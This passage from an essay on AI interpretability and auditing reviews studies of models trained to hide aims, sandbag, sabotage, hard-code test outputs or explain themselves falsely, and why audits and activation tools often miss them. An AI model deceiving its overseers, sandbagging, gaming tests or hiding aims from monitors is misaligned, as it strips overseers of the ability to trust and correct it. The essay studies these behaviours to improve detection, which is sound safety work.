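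The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary chat. The three best tools were all black-box, meaning they used only the model's inputs and outputs. The most successful tool had another AI write many varied scraps of text for the model to continue, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%. The other two reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

Tools that read or changed activations did less well. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that received the stronger training, the auditor did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone. The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training. The auditor found their secrets 22.2% of the time on average, and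 no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The auditor was part of the problem. On one model that cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the expected test outputs, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. This was a strong clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might get more from the same tool, so these figures may understate what activations can reveal.

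They do show how little a clean audit proves. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and an auditor who catches 58% of such aims finds nothing. The chance falls only to

(0.10 × 0.42) ÷ (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

With the 22.2% success rate on the hardest models, it falls to about 8%. Both figures assume that the auditor never raises a false alarm. *AuditBench* couldn't test that assumption because every model in it had a hidden behavior.

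False alarms were a serious problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study largely from the UK's AI Security Institute. Auditors had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. They classified one of the five correctly, and two once they could also train the models. Behavioural tests failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well. Probes on activations did better, but harmless oddities in the other models set them off. Training on a single correct worked example restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too. A developer could therefore remove this kind of sandbagging without being able to tell which models had it.

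Auditors do better when a model isn't hiding anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's own procedure. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs hadn't been trained to conceal anything, so this is evidence about open misbehaviour, not hidden aims.

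### Does the model explain itself?

Looking inside a model ought to help most when the model's explanation of its own decisions is missing or false. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small language models. Each model used a secret rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. It was given ten facts for each decision, and the rule depended on one to four of them. A third of the models were trained to explain their rule truthfully, a third to explain it falsely, and a third were not trained to explain it. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and was scored on the percentage of other decisions it predicted correctly.

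| What the model had learned | Ten decisions only | With the model's explanation | With relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| To explain truthfully | 73.0 | 81.8 | 79.4 |
| No explanation | 75.0 | 76.4 | 79.7 |
| To explain falsely | 75.0 | 73.1 | 78.7 |

Relevance patching uses the network's internals to estimate how much each fact influenced a decision. Asking the models was the best method when they were honest, but it was worse than ignoring them when they weren't. In that second case, relevance patching gave the auditor an advantage of about four points. The advantage was larger on the easier task of naming the facts that mattered, where relevance patching raised the auditor's score from 61.6 to 78.4 for models with no training in explaining. This score penalises both omissions and wrong inclusions.

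Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found out why by checking what the tools' scores depended on. Whether a fact belonged to the secret rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but no more than about 2% in the scores from sparse autoencoders and another tool that reads activations. Their scores mostly reflected which facts the model was given, while the auditor needed to know which facts changed its decision. This fits Woodward's account well, because a list of active concepts doesn't answer the what-if question that he says an explanation must answer.

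Planted rules may be easier to find than behaviour that arises by itself. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the results of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused the mistake. An AI investigator collected thousands of explanations like this by editing prompts and counting how many replies changed.

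A second AI then read a conversation and predicted whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. It could consult a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder of the kind Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None of these tools improved its predictions, even when the researchers repeated the test with AIs from three companies. The tools' outputs usually included both what the edit changed and the behaviour. But the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

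Karvonen and colleagues also question how much natural language autoencoders help researchers generate hypotheses. They looked at four published cases in which the autoencoders' descriptions had pointed researchers to a cause, including the Russian replies to English questions. They report that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

They think the tools do better in auditing games because narrow training leaves an obvious trace, a concept that is active even though nothing in the conversation mentions it. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), such a tool matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tests of uncovering a model's secret. Even in these games, the benefit depends on what researchers plant. According to *How to train your model organism* (2026), three interpretability methods helped auditors find a planted racial bias, but one of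 them, steering, made a planted age bias harder to find.

It isn't obvious which of these cases a real hidden aim would resemble. The causes that Karvonen and colleagues studied were in the prompt, where anyone could edit them. A hidden aim would be in the model and might never appear in the prompt, so it might leave the kind of trace that these tools are good at finding. But an aim that developed gradually over the whole of training might not stand out from the rest of what the model had learned. The researchers also barred the tools from changing the model's internals, because that would have come close to running the experiment the tools were supposed to predict. Their result therefore counts against reading activations but doesn't test patching.

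### How much would be enough to rule an aim out?

All of these audits look for an aim. Showing that a model has none is harder, and seems to be the task a complete decomposition is best suited for.

In an older online discussion, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, participants tried to work out how complete the decomposition would have to be. One way to measure completeness is to replace a model with an explanation of it and see how much of the model's performance remains. One participant argued that even 98% is too little, because small models can already do much of what large models do, such as getting grammar right. By this participant's rough estimate, an explanation that recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would do no better than GPT-3.5, so it might leave out the abilities that made GPT-4 worth worrying about.

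Another participant replied that the important differences between the two models might be concentrated in a few places, which researchers could study directly. But they still thought that ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features would take an explanation that was something like 99.9% complete. Their best example at the time was an explanation of a single attention head in GPT-2 Small, which recovered 30% to 77% of that head's contribution, depending on how strictly they applied it.

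These thresholds are guesses, and a small gap could be harmless if it contained only rounding errors. But the argument seems right that an average can't show what is in the gap. This is the sampling problem again, because a developer who has explained 99% of a model doesn't know whether the remaining 1% is typical of the rest.

### What practitioners want from interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) for trying to see inside models much more clearly before they become overwhelmingly powerful. His main reason is that a model could have hidden aims. He compares checking for deceit by talking to a model to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants something like an MRI scan that would be highly likely to reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. He also wants developers not to train models on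 the scan's results, because a model could then learn to hide those tendencies from the scan.

Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but that even a small one might contain a billion concepts. He admitted that there was a gap between knowing a model's features and circuits and making the model safer. In one exercise, several teams found a fault that colleagues had planted, some of them with the help of interpretability tools, but he said these methods still needed scaling up. He expected the scan to be ready in five to ten years and worried that powerful AI would arrive first.

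Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied the next month in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They think that large models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists don't forecast by following molecules. They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph. They argue that any explanation short enough to understand would leave out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. As an example of the field's record, they cite DeepMind researchers who spent months tracing one ability in the 70-billion-weight Chinchilla, and whose account worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

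The point about rare cases is a good one, but it applies equally to theories of the whole model. A theory like "It concedes more on hard puzzles" is also short and also leaves out the exceptions. The point about compression is weaker, because explaining why a model gave one answer doesn't require fitting the whole model into a paragraph.

Like Amodei, Hendrycks and Hiscott want to look inside models rather than rely on behaviour alone, but they disagree with him about whether to look for parts. They favour representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns of activity spread across many neurons, much as work on persona vectors does. They agree that people should try to understand AI models at some level, that an MRI for AI would be useful, and that some mechanistic research can continue with less money.

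The Google DeepMind team changed its mind because of its own results. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and expected a detector built from their features to work better on unfamiliar data than a simpler one, but the detector generally didn't. Nanda now says that sparse autoencoders are "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simple probes and steering when researchers already know which concept they want. The team recommends starting with the method that takes the least effort, such as reading what the model writes, and judging every method by whether it succeeds at a task that matters.

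Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. His team doesn't claim that full reverse-engineering is useless or should stop, and it can't rule out that more time and investment would make it work. Nanda doesn't present his own approach as a complete solution either. The team's practice tasks are proxies for the problem it cares about, so success on them can mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model thinks something like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark of models that think this way, yet miss a model that deceives people strategically without having such an explicit thought.
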